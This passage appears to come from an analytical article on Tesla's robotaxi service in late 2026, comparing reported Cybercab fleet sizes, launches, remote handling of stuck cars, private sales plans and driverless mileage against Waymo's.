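Musk described the robotaxi service's progress at Tesla's annual meeting at its Austin factory. National Business Daily reported that the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida and that the Cybercab was running in Austin and Dallas. Musk said the Cybercab would go to Las Vegas and Arizona after Miami. All of Tesla's models might eventually join the robotaxi fleet.

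Tesla also said it had more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas. IT之家 had reported the day before that the whole robotaxi fleet was over 1,000. Both figures can be true, but more than 1,000 Cybercabs plus the 409 Model Ys Tesla had registered in Texas by September would bring the total above 1,400. Neither report makes clear how many of the cars were carrying riders in a given week, and the difference between fleet size and cars in service had mattered a great deal in September.

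The Cybercab's launch in Miami was set for 10 December. Model Ys had been carrying riders there since July, so the summary at the top of Kothari's article is misleading when it calls the launch an expansion of the robotaxi service to Miami.

Launches in Las Vegas and Arizona would be more important because they would take the service to a third and a fourth state. 中财网's *马斯克避谈特斯拉SpaceX合并 股东失望离场* (2026), another Chinese report, said the robotaxi service would soon arrive in both but gave no date. Tesla was already five months behind its original target for Las Vegas and Phoenix.

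Musk also said that Tesla employees remotely move Cybercabs that get stuck, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). In March, Tesla had called remote driving a last resort.

Musk gave no figure for how often the cars get stuck. If each of 1,000 cars needed a remote employee to move it once a week, Tesla's staff would have to do this more than 140 times a day, compared with about four times a day for the 30 cars it had in May. The company must have made its cars get stuck less often, hired more people to move them, or both.

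### Cybercabs for private buyers

Tesla planned to sell its first Cybercabs to private buyers before the end of the year. It raised the possibility in October, and in November it began inviting selected customers to order one for personal use. The car costs $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving subscription, or almost $48,000 over five years. Buyers cannot save money by cancelling the subscription and driving themselves, because the car has no controls.

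Dow (2026) objected in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that a buyer would not be able to use the car at all. The criticism was reasonable in October, because Tesla had just postponed unsupervised driving for customers until 2027.

By December Tesla planned to sell only "a few" cars that month, for use in limited zones, and to increase sales in 2027. 中财网 reported that the software owners would use to free a stuck car was unfinished, and that Musk expected it within a week or two. No delivery to a private buyer appears to have been reported by 5 December.

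A handful of sales would barely change the number of driverless Teslas. But the cars sold would be the first driverless Teslas that customers were allowed to own, and Musk's largest forecasts had depended on customer-owned driverless cars. Because they would be new vehicles of a different model, they would not show that Tesla could make existing customers' cars driverless with an update.

### Waymo in the autumn

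Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 14 cities at the start of September, the Associated Press reported. It had added about 500 cars and three cities since mid-June. That month, its fleet was about 20 times as large as Tesla's driverless fleet on the tracker.

If Tesla had just over 1,000 cars in December, that ratio had fallen to about four to one, though Waymo probably also added cars during the autumn. Tesla's fleet was growing much faster in percentage terms, which is easier from a small base.

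When Musk declared a win over Waymo in mid-October, Tesla had driven at most 558,000 driverless miles in a week. Waymo had averaged nearly 4 million a week in the spring, seven times as many. Tesla averaged just over a million a week between 18 October and 2 December, a little more than a quarter of Waymo's spring average.

Kothari's figure of over 200 million miles for Waymo was out of date, as Waymo had passed 270 million by the end of June. If Waymo kept up its spring pace, it had driven about 350 million miles by early December, 35 times Tesla's total.
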